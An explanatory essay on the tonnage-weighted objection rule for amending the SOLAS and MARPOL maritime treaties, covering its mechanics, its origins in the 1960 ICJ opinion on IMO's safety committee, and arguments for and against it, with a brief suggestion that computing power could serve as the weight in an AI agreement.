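# Tonnage-weighted objection thresholds in SOLAS and MARPOL, and whether computing power could play the same part in an AI agreement

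## How the objection rule works and how objections are counted

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency responsible for the safety and security of shipping and for preventing pollution from ships. It is based in London and has 176 member states and three associate members, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). According to IMO, a conference in Geneva adopted its founding convention in 1948, the convention entered into force in 1958, and the organisation took its present name in 1982.

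Two of IMO's main treaties are SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, and MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships of 1973. Both consist of a short set of articles, which lay down the basic legal obligations, and much longer technical annexes on matters such as lifeboats, radio equipment and fuel. Governments revise the annexes often, and they do it mostly by tacit acceptance. Under this procedure an amendment counts as accepted on a set date unless enough parties object first. (A party is a state bound by the treaty; SOLAS uses the term "Contracting Government".)

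An amendment fails if objections come either from about one-third of the parties or from parties, however few, that together hold at least half of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant fleet. The tonnage test is unusual because it gives a government more say the more of the world's shipping sails under its flag. An agreement on artificial intelligence could in principle copy it, using a state's share of computing power instead of its share of tonnage.

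### One amendment from proposal to binding rule

In spring 2026 governments agreed to make the North-East Atlantic an emission control area, where ships must meet stricter limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot. The change was an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution, so it had to follow the steps in Article 16 of the treaty. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986) reprints that article in a schedule.

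IMO's Secretary-General must first send a proposed amendment to every IMO member and every party, at least six months before the committee considers it. In this case the committee was the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC). The circular letter, IMO's *Amendments to MARPOL Annex VI* (2025), gave its session dates as 27 April to 1 May 2026, so the letter had to reach governments by late October 2025.

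The committee then votes on adoption, which requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Parties that are not members of IMO may take part. In its questions and answers on shipping's greenhouse-gas rules, IMO says that its committees usually work by consensus and vote only when consensus fails, that only "yes" and "no" votes count, and that only parties to Annex VI may vote on matters under it.

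Adopting an amendment starts the objection period but doesn't yet bind any government. Under MARPOL, this period must last at least ten months. In the resolution adopting the North-East Atlantic amendment, IMO's committee set the acceptance date as 1 March 2027, ten months after the session closed and so practically the minimum. A government that wants to object writes to the Secretary-General, who passes the objection on to all the other parties so they can follow the tally. If neither count reaches its threshold by 1 March, the amendment counts as accepted, and governments don't have to sign anything.

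The amendment enters into force six months after acceptance. *North-east Atlantic joins the expanding network of ECAs*, published by DNV, a classification society that surveys and certifies ships, gives the date as 1 September 2027. From then on the amendment binds every party except those that objected and those that declared in advance that their express approval would be necessary.

MARPOL amendments commonly take ten months from adoption to acceptance and another six to enter into force. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.278(70)* (2016) created a reporting system for ships' fuel consumption. The committee adopted these amendments on 28 October 2016 and set 1 September 2017 for acceptance and 1 March 2018 for entry into force. IMO expects the same sixteen months for the Net-Zero Framework, a disputed package of fuel standards and emissions charges. Governments have now put off its adoption until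 October 2027, as reported in Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

SOLAS amendments tend to take longer. IMO's *Resolution MSC.65(68)* (1997) introduced new stability rules for passenger ships and a regulation on vessel traffic services, a kind of traffic control for busy waters. The Maritime Safety Committee, which handles SOLAS, adopted it on 4 June 1997. The amendments were accepted on 1 January 1999 and entered into force on 1 July 1999, almost 25 months after adoption.

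### SOLAS and MARPOL side by side

The SOLAS amendment procedure is in Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces. The article closely resembles MARPOL's Article 16, but several differences in wording affect who can stop an amendment.

| | SOLAS, Article VIII(b) | MARPOL, Article 16(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least one-third of all parties present | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting; no quorum in the article |
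| Objection period | Two years from the date IMO sends out the adopted text, or another period of at least one year if two-thirds of those voting choose it | Whatever period the committee sets, but at least ten months |
| State count | More than one-third of the parties | Not less than one-third of the parties |
| Tonnage count | Parties with at least 50% of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant fleet | The same |
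| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | Six months after acceptance |
| Parts outside tacit acceptance | The articles; Chapter I of the Annex | The articles; Protocol II; any new annex |
| Explicit acceptance needs | Two-thirds of the parties | Two-thirds of the parties, with at least 50% of world gross tonnage |

The last row shows explicit acceptance, the older way of amending treaties, in which an adopted amendment takes effect only after enough parties have declared that they accept it. SOLAS keeps it for the articles and for Chapter I, the general provisions on surveys and certificates. MARPOL keeps it for the articles, for Protocol II on arbitration, and for any new annex.

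These exclusions prevent a committee from using tacit acceptance to change the objection rule, which is itself in the articles. Under MARPOL, an amendment to an annex must also relate to the substance of that annex and be consistent with the articles. A new subject needs explicit acceptance only if it requires its own annex. Tacit acceptance is available for the Net-Zero Framework because the framework takes the form of amendments to Annex VI.

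Both treaties also allow amendment by a special conference, which IMO must convene if a party requests one and at least one-third of the parties agree. The conference also needs a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, and the same acceptance rules apply unless the conference decides otherwise.

### What an objection does for the state that lodges it

An objection counts towards defeating the amendment for everybody, and it exempts the objector if the amendment is accepted anyway. Under SOLAS, an accepted amendment enters into force for all parties except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objection. Under MARPOL, a party that declined an amendment is treated as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment only, which has the same effect. The other parties therefore cannot bind a state to a technical amendment if it objects in time.

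Under SOLAS, a ship's flag state, the state where it is registered, certifies that the ship meets the treaty's standards, and other parties must normally honour the certificates. If the flag state has objected to an amendment, however, parties that accepted the amendment no longer have to honour its certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Because port states may inspect foreign ships, exemption from the amendment may be worth little to an owner whose ships call at ports in accepting states.

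SOLAS also gives governments a milder option than objecting. Before an amendment enters into force, a government may give notice that it exempts itself for up to a year, or longer if two-thirds of the committee agreed to that at adoption. If it does, the other parties must keep honouring its certificates.

Under MARPOL, a party may notify IMO that an annex amendment will not enter into force for it without its express approval. The wording of Article 16 separates this notice from an objection, so the notice should not count towards either threshold. A MARPOL party can therefore stay out of an amendment without helping to block it. A SOLAS party that wants to stay out permanently has to object, and its tonnage then counts towards blocking the amendment, even if the party does not mind others applying it.

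Some governments have expressed reservations about pending SOLAS amendments that would give coastal states free access to basic ship-tracking data. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* warns that the amendments could fail on the tonnage criteria as a result.

### The state count

MARPOL Annex VI has 108 parties, according to IMO. If all of them vote yes or no on an amendment, adoption takes 72 votes, which leaves at most 36 against. Those 36 governments are exactly one-third of the parties, so they meet MARPOL's objection threshold of "not less than one-third" and could still defeat the amendment by objecting after it is adopted. Under SOLAS's wording, "more than one-third", they would need one more government to object.

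The difference of one objector matters only in a tie of this kind, and only if the number of parties is divisible by three. With 109 parties, adoption would take 73 votes, so the losing side could have at most 36, one short of the 37 objections required under either treaty's wording.

When every government votes, the count of objecting states adds little to the adoption vote. A group large enough to object successfully was also large enough, give or take one government, to prevent adoption. The state count can therefore block an adopted amendment only if some governments change their minds during the objection period.

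When some parties do not vote, the losing side is too small to reach the objection threshold on its own. Suppose that only 60 of the 108 parties vote, and they split 40 to 20. The amendment passes with the support of just 37% of the parties. The objection threshold is still one-third of all 108, or 36, so the 20 opponents need objections from another 16 governments among the 48 that did not vote or the 40 that voted yes. In general, if *V* of *N* parties vote and the losing side is as large as the rule allows, it has *V*/3 members and needs *N*/3 objections. It is therefore (*N* − *V*)/3 short, which is one-third of the number of parties that did not vote.

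Under SOLAS's quorum rule, a treaty with 108 parties would need 36 present to vote on an amendment. If all 36 voted, 24 could adopt it for everybody. The other 84 governments could then stop it only by objecting during the objection period.

Non-voting on this scale occurs at IMO. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee held a roll-call vote on a resolution about the safety of shipping around the Strait of Hormuz. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records 59 votes in favour and 2 against, with 33 abstentions and 27 members not in the room, out of 121 entitled to vote. Almost half voted neither for nor against. The resolution was political, needed only a simple majority and did not amend a treaty, so the vote is weak evidence about how governments behave on technical amendments. It does suggest that on a contested subject, the governments that don't vote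 can be numerous enough to decide the state count later.

### The tonnage count

Each party has one vote on adoption, whatever the size of its fleet. The tonnage count, by contrast, weights objections by fleet size and requires no minimum number of states. One government with half of the world's tonnage could therefore defeat an amendment alone. No state has that much, but a few registers, including Panama's and Liberia's, are very large, so a coalition of far fewer than 36 states can reach the threshold.

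The unit is gross tonnage (GT), which the British Department for Transport's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) describes as the result of a formula based on the volume of a ship's enclosed spaces. It is not a weight, and it differs from deadweight tonnage (dwt), which many fleet statistics use and which measures how much a ship can carry. At the end of 2025 the world's trading fleet came to 1,651 million GT and 2,421 million dwt. On these figures, objectors would together need a little over 825 million GT.

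Fleets rank differently by gross tonnage and by deadweight. A cruise ship encloses a large volume but carries little cargo, so it adds much more to its flag's gross tonnage than to its deadweight, while the reverse is true of an ore carrier. At the end of 2025, Britain's trading fleet was 28th in the world by gross tonnage and 31st by deadweight. Because the objection threshold uses gross tonnage, estimates of a blocking coalition's share based on deadweight tables will be somewhat wrong. The UK register had also lost 12% of its gross tonnage in a year, mainly because a small number of large passenger ships left the flag. For a register of that size, a few owners' decisions about where to register can noticeably change the state's weight in the objection count.

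Neither Article VIII nor Article 16 specifies which data IMO should use for the count, on what date to measure the fleets, or how small a ship can be and still belong to the "world's merchant fleet". In practice, fleet statistics depend heavily on commercial databases. The Department for Transport's *Shipping fleet statistics notes and definitions* attributes its world figures to IHS Global for the years up to 2021 and to Sea/ by Maritech from 2022. In its latest release, the department also began to include some coastal and domestic vessels that have no IMO number, which made up 1.8% of the world fleet by gross tonnage. A revision of that size is harmless in most uses, but it could matter a good deal if objecting parties held 49 or 50% of the tonnage.

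### Half of whose fleet?

Both treaties measure the objectors' tonnage against that of the whole world fleet, including ships registered in states that are not parties to the treaty. Those states cannot object, but their ships count toward the total of which the objectors must hold half, so their tonnage in effect counts as consent.

Measuring objections against the world fleet rather than the parties' own tonnage currently makes little difference for Annex VI. Its parties hold over 97% of world tonnage, so objectors need about 51.5% of the parties' tonnage instead of 50%. The required share rises quickly as membership shrinks. If the parties to a treaty held 75% of world tonnage, objectors would need two-thirds of the parties' tonnage. If the parties held 60%, objectors would need 83%. Below 50%, the parties could not reach the tonnage threshold even if all of them objected, and they could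 block an amendment only through the state count. This could happen under MARPOL's optional annexes, because only the states bound by an annex count as parties when it is amended, while the denominator remains the world fleet.

One IMO treaty in force, the 1988 Load Lines Protocol, instead leaves non-parties' tonnage out of the calculation. The protocol concerns the marks on a ship's hull that show how deep the ship may safely sit in the water. Article VI, as reproduced in Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Protocol of 1988 relating to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* (1988), sets the threshold at half of the gross tonnage "of all the merchant fleets of all Parties". Objectors therefore need half of the parties' tonnage, however many states stay outside the treaty.

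The Maritime Safety Committee used this formula in IMO's *Resolution MSC.591(111)* (2026), which amends the rules on guard rails and bulwarks and will count as accepted on 1 July 2027 unless enough parties object. IMO was less careful in an earlier resolution under the same Protocol, with entry into force on 1 July 2006, which put "the world's merchant fleet" where the Protocol refers to the fleets of the parties. If objections had been close to the threshold, this difference in wording could have determined whether the amendment failed.

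Drafters who borrow this rule for another field also have to choose whether to measure the objectors' share against the world total or the members' total. Using the world total makes it harder to block an amendment while important states are still outside the agreement. If only members' holdings count towards the total, the largest member may be able to block an amendment alone when the other large holders have not joined.

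### When silence means refusal

Under MARPOL, unlike SOLAS, the committee adopting an amendment to an annex may decide that tacit acceptance will not apply. The amendment then needs explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, whose combined fleets must make up at least half of world gross tonnage. Article 16 does not specify what majority the committee needs to require explicit acceptance. A government could argue for a simple majority, which is the normal rule for IMO committee decisions, or for two-thirds, which is the rule for adopting a treaty amendment. The question became a practical one in 2025, when opponents of the Net-Zero Framework tried to make it subject to explicit acceptance.

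Tacit acceptance hardly changed the number of governments needed to stop an amendment. With 108 parties, explicit acceptance requires 72 to accept, so an amendment fails if 37 do not. Under tacit acceptance, 36 objections defeat it. Governments can block an amendment under explicit acceptance by doing nothing, whereas under tacit acceptance each objecting government must make a decision, write to IMO and let every other party see its name.

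Suppose that, of 108 parties, 50 formally accept an amendment, 8 object, and 50 do nothing, perhaps because the ministry is busy or the subject matters little to them. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment enters into force and binds the 100 parties that did not object, as long as the 8 objectors hold less than half of the world's tonnage. If the treaty required explicit acceptance, the same responses would not bring the amendment into force. Even if acceptances later rose to 72 and the tonnage condition were met, the amendment would bind only the parties that had accepted it, and the treaty sets no deadline for acceptance.

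The nearly 3% of the world fleet outside Annex VI makes an amendment slightly harder to block under tacit acceptance but easier to block under explicit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, the accepting parties must reach half of the world fleet without those ships, so a group of parties with somewhat more than 47% of world tonnage can stop an amendment by not accepting it.

The Load Lines Convention of 1966, the parent of the 1988 Protocol, is an extreme case of silence holding up an amendment. In November 1975 IMO's Assembly adopted an amendment that would have given the Convention its own tacit acceptance procedure, including a tonnage count based on the parties' fleets, but governments had to accept that amendment explicitly. The Secretary-General sent it out in February 1976 with a reminder of the Assembly's invitation to accept it "at the earliest possible date". i-law's *1975 Amendments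 to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* still lists it as "Not yet in force".

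## The case for weighting by tonnage, and how the drafters came to it

States with large merchant fleets had a privileged position in IMO well before governments wrote the tonnage count into MARPOL in 1973 and SOLAS in 1974. At first, they had reserved seats on a committee. A dispute over who was entitled to those seats led the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, to issue an advisory opinion, *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960). The Court measured shipping nations by their registered gross tonnage, and governments later based the objection rule on the same measure.

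### Reserved seats on the safety committee

The convention that founded IMO, then called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), created a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 members, elected by the Assembly, where every member state has a vote. All 14 needed an important interest in maritime safety, and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations", a phrase the International Court of Justice later had to interpret. The remaining seats were for states with other interests at sea, such as those that supplied many crew members or carried many passengers, and for the major geographical areas.

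SOLAS gave this committee a large part in changing safety rules. The 1948 version already provided for the committee to recommend amendments to the Assembly, although the committee did not exist until the Assembly first elected it in January 1959.

The 1960 version of SOLAS, which i-law reproduces, kept the same route. A government proposed an amendment, and the committee had to recommend it by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly then had to adopt it, also by two-thirds. After that came explicit acceptance: the amendment took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, including two-thirds of the governments on the committee. (Governments could also amend the treaty by unanimous agreement or through a special conference.)

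An amendment needed the support of ten of the 14 committee members to reach two-thirds. If all 14 voted, five could stop it at the recommendation stage. Five members could also stop it later by not accepting it, even if every other party had accepted it. The eight ship-owning nations were too few to push an amendment through the committee on their own, but any five of them could block one.

This was a crude way to weight states by their stake in shipping. The committee member with the largest fleet had no more say than the one with the eighth largest, and the state with the ninth largest might have no say at all. Five of the six governments elected for other reasons could also block an amendment, even if they had almost no ships between them. Because acceptance had to be explicit, members could block an amendment simply by neglecting to accept it.

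Under the 1948 and 1960 treaties, a government could exempt its own ships from an amendment without this power, by declaring before the amendment came into force that it did not accept it. The committee's extra weight mattered because it let a few governments block an amendment for everyone else.

### Liberia and Panama go to court

When the Assembly met to elect the first committee, it had a working paper that ranked member states by registered tonnage. Liberia was third and Panama eighth, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*, but the Assembly elected neither. Both were open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, and several of the older shipping nations did not think such fleets really belonged to the flag state. Liberia proposed that the Assembly ask the Court whether it had constituted the committee lawfully.

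The case depended partly on whether the Assembly had any choice. The Assembly's defenders pointed to the word "elected", which normally implies freedom to prefer one candidate to another. They also argued that somebody had to judge whether a candidate had the required "important interest" in maritime safety, and the Assembly had judged that Liberia and Panama did not.

Governments also disagreed about what made a nation "ship-owning". Liberia and Panama argued that every ship on a state's register counted as its own. Their opponents argued that the ships had to belong to the state's own nationals, so a tanker owned by New York investors would add nothing to Liberia's total. These opponents appealed to the idea of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, which governments had written into the Geneva Convention on the High Seas in 1958.

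The Court found, by nine votes to five, that the Assembly had not constituted the committee in accordance with the convention. It reasoned that governments had reserved the seats to guarantee that the largest ship-owning nations would predominate on the committee, and that this guarantee would fail if the Assembly could pick those nations without an objective test. The Court also held that a nation with one of the largest fleets had, by implication, the required interest in maritime safety, so the Assembly had nothing to judge on that point.

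Once there had to be an objective test, the Court took it as plain that the test concerned tonnage. It then chose registered tonnage over ownership, for three main reasons:

- The founding convention itself counted fleets by tonnage elsewhere. It could enter into force only when its parties included seven states with at least one million gross tons of shipping each.
- The Assembly had worked from registered tonnage in practice, both in the list it used for the election and in dividing the organisation's expenses among its members.
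- Registered tonnage was certain and easy to apply. To rank states by ownership, somebody would have had to trace the nationality of the shareholders and other beneficial owners behind every merchant ship.

The Court considered it unnecessary to decide what the "genuine link" required. In 1961 the Assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one.

President Klaestad, dissenting, thought that an automatic test was incompatible with an election. He considered that the Assembly had acted within its discretion, so he saw no need to choose between registration and ownership. Judge Moreno Quintana, also dissenting, agreed that a power to elect could not coexist with a duty to choose a particular country. But he also considered ownership more important than registration, because it reflected an economic reality that a flag alone did not.

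The opinion gives only limited support to tonnage weighting, because the judges were interpreting a phrase in an existing treaty that already presupposed that large fleets deserved special representation. They did not have to decide whether that was fair, or whether registration was the best evidence of a state's stake in safe shipping. Their practical argument does apply to other rules, however. An organisation that ranks states by their fleets needs a figure it can establish without investigating the owners of thousands of ships.

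The opinion also affects how to read the present objection rule. SOLAS and MARPOL refer to the "combined merchant fleets" of the objecting parties but do not define a state's merchant fleet. It is much safer to read the phrase as the ships on each party's register, because governments drafted it little more than a decade after the Court had rejected ownership as a test in the same organisation. The opinion was advisory and concerned another treaty, so it does not settle the meaning.

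### From seats to shares

Governments also used fleet size to decide when a new treaty could enter into force. They switched to percentages for this purpose before objections required a tonnage count.

| Decision | Measure of shipping interest | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the safety committee, from 1959 | Rank by fleet size | At least 8 of 14 seats for the largest ship-owning nations |
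| Accepting an amendment to SOLAS 1960 | A seat on the committee | Two-thirds of the parties, including two-thirds of the governments on the committee |
| Bringing SOLAS 1960 into force | A fleet above a fixed size | 15 acceptances, 7 of them from states with at least 1 million GT each |
| Bringing MARPOL 1973 into force | Share of world tonnage | 15 states with at least 50% of world gross tonnage |
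| Bringing SOLAS 1974 into force | Share of world tonnage | 25 states with at least 50% of world gross tonnage |
| Defeating an amendment under MARPOL or SOLAS 1974 | Share of world tonnage | Objections from parties with at least 50% of world gross tonnage, or from about one-third of the parties |

The fixed threshold of one million tons per state in SOLAS 1960 was a weak test of support. Seven states with a million tons each and eight with no ships could have brought the treaty into force, with only seven million tons between them. A fixed figure also becomes a smaller share of the world fleet as the fleet grows. One million GT was about 0.06% of the world's trading fleet at the end of 2025. A threshold set as a percentage of world tonnage rises with the fleet, and it gives a very large register more weight than one that just reaches a million tons.

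States disagreed about how high the percentage should be. A working paper from the 1973 conference that drew up MARPOL lists proposals of 30, 40 and 65% for entry into force, and the conference settled on 50%. A low figure lets a treaty start early, but most of the world's ships may then compete without being bound by its rules. A high figure makes the treaty more effective once it starts, but lets a few large fleets delay it. The 1969 convention on measuring ships' tonnage required 65% and took 13 years to enter into force.

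MARPOL's own condition for entry into force was hard enough to meet. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified the treaty, with less than 1% of the world fleet between them. Technical difficulties with its rules on chemical cargoes were a major reason. Governments had to amend it through a protocol in 1978 before it could enter into force, which it did in 1983.

SOLAS fared better under the new kind of entry condition, which is in Article X of the 1974 treaty as i-law reproduces it. The 1960 treaty took almost five years to enter into force and the 1974 treaty about five and a half, according to Cowley's table of SOLAS conferences in the library of the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology. Requiring half the world's tonnage therefore delayed entry into force by at most a few months, although other things also changed between the two treaties.

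### Why objections needed a tonnage count

The drafters of 1973 and 1974 adopted tacit acceptance mainly because explicit acceptance was so slow. Cowley lists six sets of SOLAS amendments from 1966 to 1973 that never entered into force because too few states ratified them. The British government gave the same reason in the House of Lords, telling peers that the 1974 conference had agreed on an accelerated procedure to prevent such delays in future (Hansard, 1977).

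Tacit acceptance can speed up amendments without a tonnage count. IMO's 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea already used it, and an amendment to that treaty fails only if more than one-third of the parties object, regardless of how many ships they have. A year later, MARPOL's drafters added a tonnage count alongside the state count, and the SOLAS conference followed them.

The older rule suggests why. Under SOLAS 1960, an amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties and two-thirds of the governments on the safety committee. If the drafters had simply reversed that rule, so that silence meant consent, more than one-third of either group could have blocked an amendment by objecting. The committee threshold would have preserved the influence of the ship-owning nations.

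By then, however, the reserved seats were being phased out. Article VIII of the 1974 treaty (in the text on i-law) sends amendments to an "expanded Maritime Safety Committee", in which every party may take part. In October 1974, weeks before the SOLAS conference adopted the treaty, IMO's Assembly also voted to open the committee's ordinary membership to all member states. MARPOL amendments, too, went to a committee without reserved seats. Once every party belongs to the committee, counting the committee's governments amounts to counting the parties again. To keep a separate way of blocking amendments, states with large fleets needed another measure, and the rules on entry into force already used a share of tonnage.

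That also offers the most plausible explanation of the 50% figure. MARPOL's conditions for explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties with at least half of world tonnage, become almost exactly the objection rule once the burden falls on objectors. On this reading, the drafters kept the conditions for positive consent and counted silence as acceptance, rather than calculating how much shipping should be enough for a veto.

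SOLAS fits the explanation less well, because explicit acceptance under the 1974 treaty requires two-thirds of the parties and has no tonnage condition. The drafters used tonnage only in the tacit acceptance procedure, under which a new rule could apply to a government that had not expressly agreed to it.

### Fairness to the states that apply the rules

One argument for the tonnage count is that governments with few ships should not be able to outvote those that would have to apply the rule. A flag state has to change its law, arrange surveys, issue new certificates and act against owners who do not comply, but each party has only one vote on adoption. Suppose ten of the 108 parties to MARPOL Annex VI held 55% of the world's tonnage and opposed an amendment that the other 98 supported. They would lose the vote 98 to 10, and they would be 26 short of the 36 objections needed to block the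 amendment under the state count.

But objecting already exempts the ten states, so the votes of the other 98 cannot impose the work of applying the amendment on them. The tonnage count also lets the ten stop the 98 from bringing the amendment into force among themselves, and fairness to the outvoted states does not obviously require that.

The argument regains some strength if the exemption is worth little in practice. If an objecting state's ships must still meet the new standard whenever they enter a foreign port, the owners on its register bear the cost of a rule that their own government rejected, and the government can protect them effectively only by blocking the amendment. How much protection the large flag states can fairly claim therefore depends on how strictly foreign ports apply the new standard to their ships.

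Even then, tonnage is an inexact measure of the burden. Surveying a ship of 200,000 GT takes more work than surveying one of 20,000 GT, but hardly ten times as much. A state with hundreds of small coasters may face more surveys and paperwork than one with a few dozen giant container ships, but have much less weight in the count. Tonnage is a better measure of what owners have at stake, because larger ships generally cost more to build, refit and fuel.

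### Competition between ships

If states with half the world's fleet rejected a rule, it would bind only the other half. Owners of ships under accepting flags would have to pay for new equipment or cleaner fuel, while ships under objecting flags carried the same cargoes more cheaply. Owners could escape the rule by changing flag, and the accepting states' registers would shrink. Registers can shrink quickly, as Britain's recently has. On this argument, it is better for an amendment to fail than to enter into force for a dwindling share of the world's ships.

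An accepted amendment can cover less than half the world fleet, because ships registered outside the treaty are not bound by it but do not count towards the objection threshold either. If the parties hold 97% of world tonnage, as they do under Annex VI, and objectors hold 49%, the amendment enters into force for the remaining 48%. If the parties held only 75%, it would cover 26% of the world fleet, and at 60% it would cover 11%. Drafters concerned mainly with competition would have required the accepting parties to hold a minimum share of tonnage.

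Competition can also become a problem before objectors reach 50%. A single exempt register with 10% of the world's ships could attract owners from everywhere else if it was willing to take them. Avoiding distortion alone would justify a far lower threshold, or a rule that no government could opt out. The 50% threshold is a compromise between keeping the rules uniform and being able to change them.

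How much uniformity matters also depends on the rule. A ship with better lifeboats protects its own crew and passengers even if other ships have none. Half the fleet burning cleaner fuel still cuts pollution, although its owners may resent paying for it. For other rules, such as which of two approaching ships must give way, partial adoption can be worse than none. This need for coordination is a reason to avoid a divided fleet, separate from the competition argument, which is about cost. Yet the collision convention of 1972, where coordination matters most, has no tonnage count.

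Port inspections weaken the competition argument further, because they take away part of the advantage of an exempt flag. Under SOLAS, accepting parties can limit that advantage by disregarding an objector's certificates. MARPOL has a similar effect through Article 5, which requires parties to apply the treaty to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that they get "no more favourable treatment". An objector counts as a non-party for the amendment it rejected, so accepting states have a basis for applying the amendment to its ships when they call.

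The effect is strongest for rules about how a ship is built or equipped. An owner cannot fit a second hull before one port and remove it before the next. If any port the ship regularly visits requires the standard, the owner bears the cost on every voyage and saves nothing by using an exempt flag. Rules about operation are easier to evade. A ship can burn cheap fuel in mid-ocean and switch to cleaner fuel as it approaches a port that checks, so the owner still saves money for most of the journey.

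Inspections also have to be frequent enough to make compliance cheaper than violation. Suppose complying with an amendment costs an owner $200,000 a year, the ship makes 12 calls a year at ports in accepting states, and inspectors check one call in ten. If each inspection leads to a detention that costs the owner $100,000, ignoring the rule costs $120,000 a year on average, so the owner saves money by not complying. If inspectors checked one call in five, the average would rise to $240,000, and complying would cost less. Ships that trade only between objecting states face no such inspections, and owners can move their least compliant ships to those routes.

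Thorough port inspections thus strengthen one argument for the tonnage count and weaken the other. Where accepting states' ports enforce a rule thoroughly, their ships are at little competitive disadvantage, but an objecting government's exemption does little for its shipowners, so its complaint about being outvoted is serious. Where ports enforce the rule poorly, the exemption is real and the outvoted government has little to complain about, but accepting states' ships are at a disadvantage. For a given amendment, an advocate of tonnage weighting can rely on one argument or on a moderate version of each, but it is hard to maintain both at full strength.

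### A veto without the power to legislate

Weighting only objections by tonnage lets states with large fleets block amendments but not pass them on their own. The ten governments with 55% of world tonnage in the example above would still need two-thirds of the parties voting to pass an amendment, so if all 108 voted, they would have to persuade 62 others. Under ordinary weighted voting, where each state's vote on adoption counts in proportion to its tonnage, the same ten could outvote everybody else on any question that needed a simple majority.

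The tonnage count protects a minority of governments only if that minority has most of the ships, as those ten do. Thirty governments with 45% of world tonnage, for example, could not block an amendment, even though they would be more than a quarter of the parties. They would fall short of the 36 governments needed for the state count and the 50% of tonnage needed for the tonnage count, and because the tests are separate, a large share in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. Ships under their own flags would still be exempt from the amendment.

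A power to block favours the rules already in force, whatever they are. Large flag states can use it to prevent a stricter standard or to stop others from loosening a standard they like. But the tonnage count doesn't help them change a rule they dislike, because that requires the same two-thirds vote as any other amendment.

Governments that can credibly threaten to defeat an amendment may also gain some influence over its wording. If supporters expect states with half the world's tonnage to object, they have a reason to offer concessions before the vote on adoption. But the blocking states still depend on others to propose and pass the text they want.

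### A number that others can check

The Court's practical argument of 1960 remains the most secure part of the case. A ship's gross tonnage appears on its certificate and follows from its dimensions by a formula that the 1969 convention on tonnage measurement laid down:

GT = K × V, where K = 0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀ V

*V* is the total volume of the ship's enclosed spaces in cubic metres. For a ship with 100,000 cubic metres, *K* is 0.3 and the gross tonnage is 30,000. Anybody with the plans can repeat the calculation, and anybody with access to a ship database can add up a flag state's total tonnage. A government that wanted to exaggerate its fleet would have to invent ships that other states could look for in port. Exaggerating would also raise its contribution to IMO's budget, which depends largely on tonnage.

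This argument is stronger today than it was when governments wrote the objection rule. The drafters chose a figure that was already public and widely used, but in 1973 and 1974 states still measured ships under differing national rules, so two identical ships could have different tonnages under different flags. The 1969 convention, which made measurement uniform, did not enter into force until 1982, and existing ships had until 1994 to adopt its measurements.

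The measurement establishes only the size of the ships on a state's register. The formula and the databases can settle whether Liberia's fleet was the third largest in the world in 1959, but they don't resolve Judge Moreno Quintana's objection that the fleet might not be Liberia's in any economic sense.

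## The case against: tonnage measures registries, not owners or those affected

Judge Moreno Quintana's complaint about Liberia's fleet applies to far more ships today than it did in 1960. Open registries held 13% of the world's ships in 1958 and about 75% sixty years later, according to the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International (2018). The share depends on which registries are counted as open, but it is large on any definition. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025), from the German shipping economics institute ISL, puts the ten biggest open registries alone at 55% of world tonnage.

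Transparency International argued that IMO's rules on money and policymaking "tip the scales" towards the states with the most registered ships, in a passage that Xinde Marine News quotes. Its summary report focused on ratification, where it wanted tonnage to count for less, but the same criticism applies to objections. A government that registers foreign-owned ships for a fee gains weight with each ship, while the governments of the owners, the crews and the polluted coasts may have hardly any.

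### Registration and ownership

None of the three states with the largest ship registers is among the three largest shipowning countries. At the start of 2026, the largest registers were those of Liberia (447 million dwt), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million). The largest owning countries were Greece (397 million dwt), China (377 million) and Japan (243 million). These figures come from *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Each group of three accounts for more than 40% of the world's carrying capacity.

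UNCTAD uses deadweight tonnage and the objection rule uses gross tonnage, but the leading registers are the same by either measure. Lloyd's List's *Top 10 flag states 2025* (2025) lists Liberia at almost 300 million GT in November 2025, Panama at about 45 million GT less than Liberia, and the Marshall Islands at almost 200 million GT.

UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) has both measures for a year earlier, in millions of dwt:

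| Start of 2025 | Owned by its companies | Under its flag | Share of owned fleet under foreign flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 398 | 53 | 88% |
| China (without Hong Kong) | 347 | 137 | 61% |
| Japan | 241 | 44 | 84% |
| Liberia | under 6 | 424 | not listed |
| Panama | under 6 | 371 | not listed |
| Marshall Islands | under 6 | 305 | not listed |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are not among the 35 largest owners. Bangladesh, in 35th place, owned 5.8 million dwt, so each of the three must have owned less than that, which was under a quarter of 1% of the world's capacity. Greek companies owned 16% of the world's capacity, but the Greek government could count only about 2% toward an objection.

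An obvious remedy would be to count ships by beneficial owner. The International Court of Justice thought this impractical in 1960, but that objection is weaker now that UNCTAD publishes ownership figures every year. UNCTAD still leaves out ships below 1,000 GT because their true owner is not always known. Transparency International, citing the OECD, says almost every ship in an open registry is registered to a shell company that exists to own that one ship.

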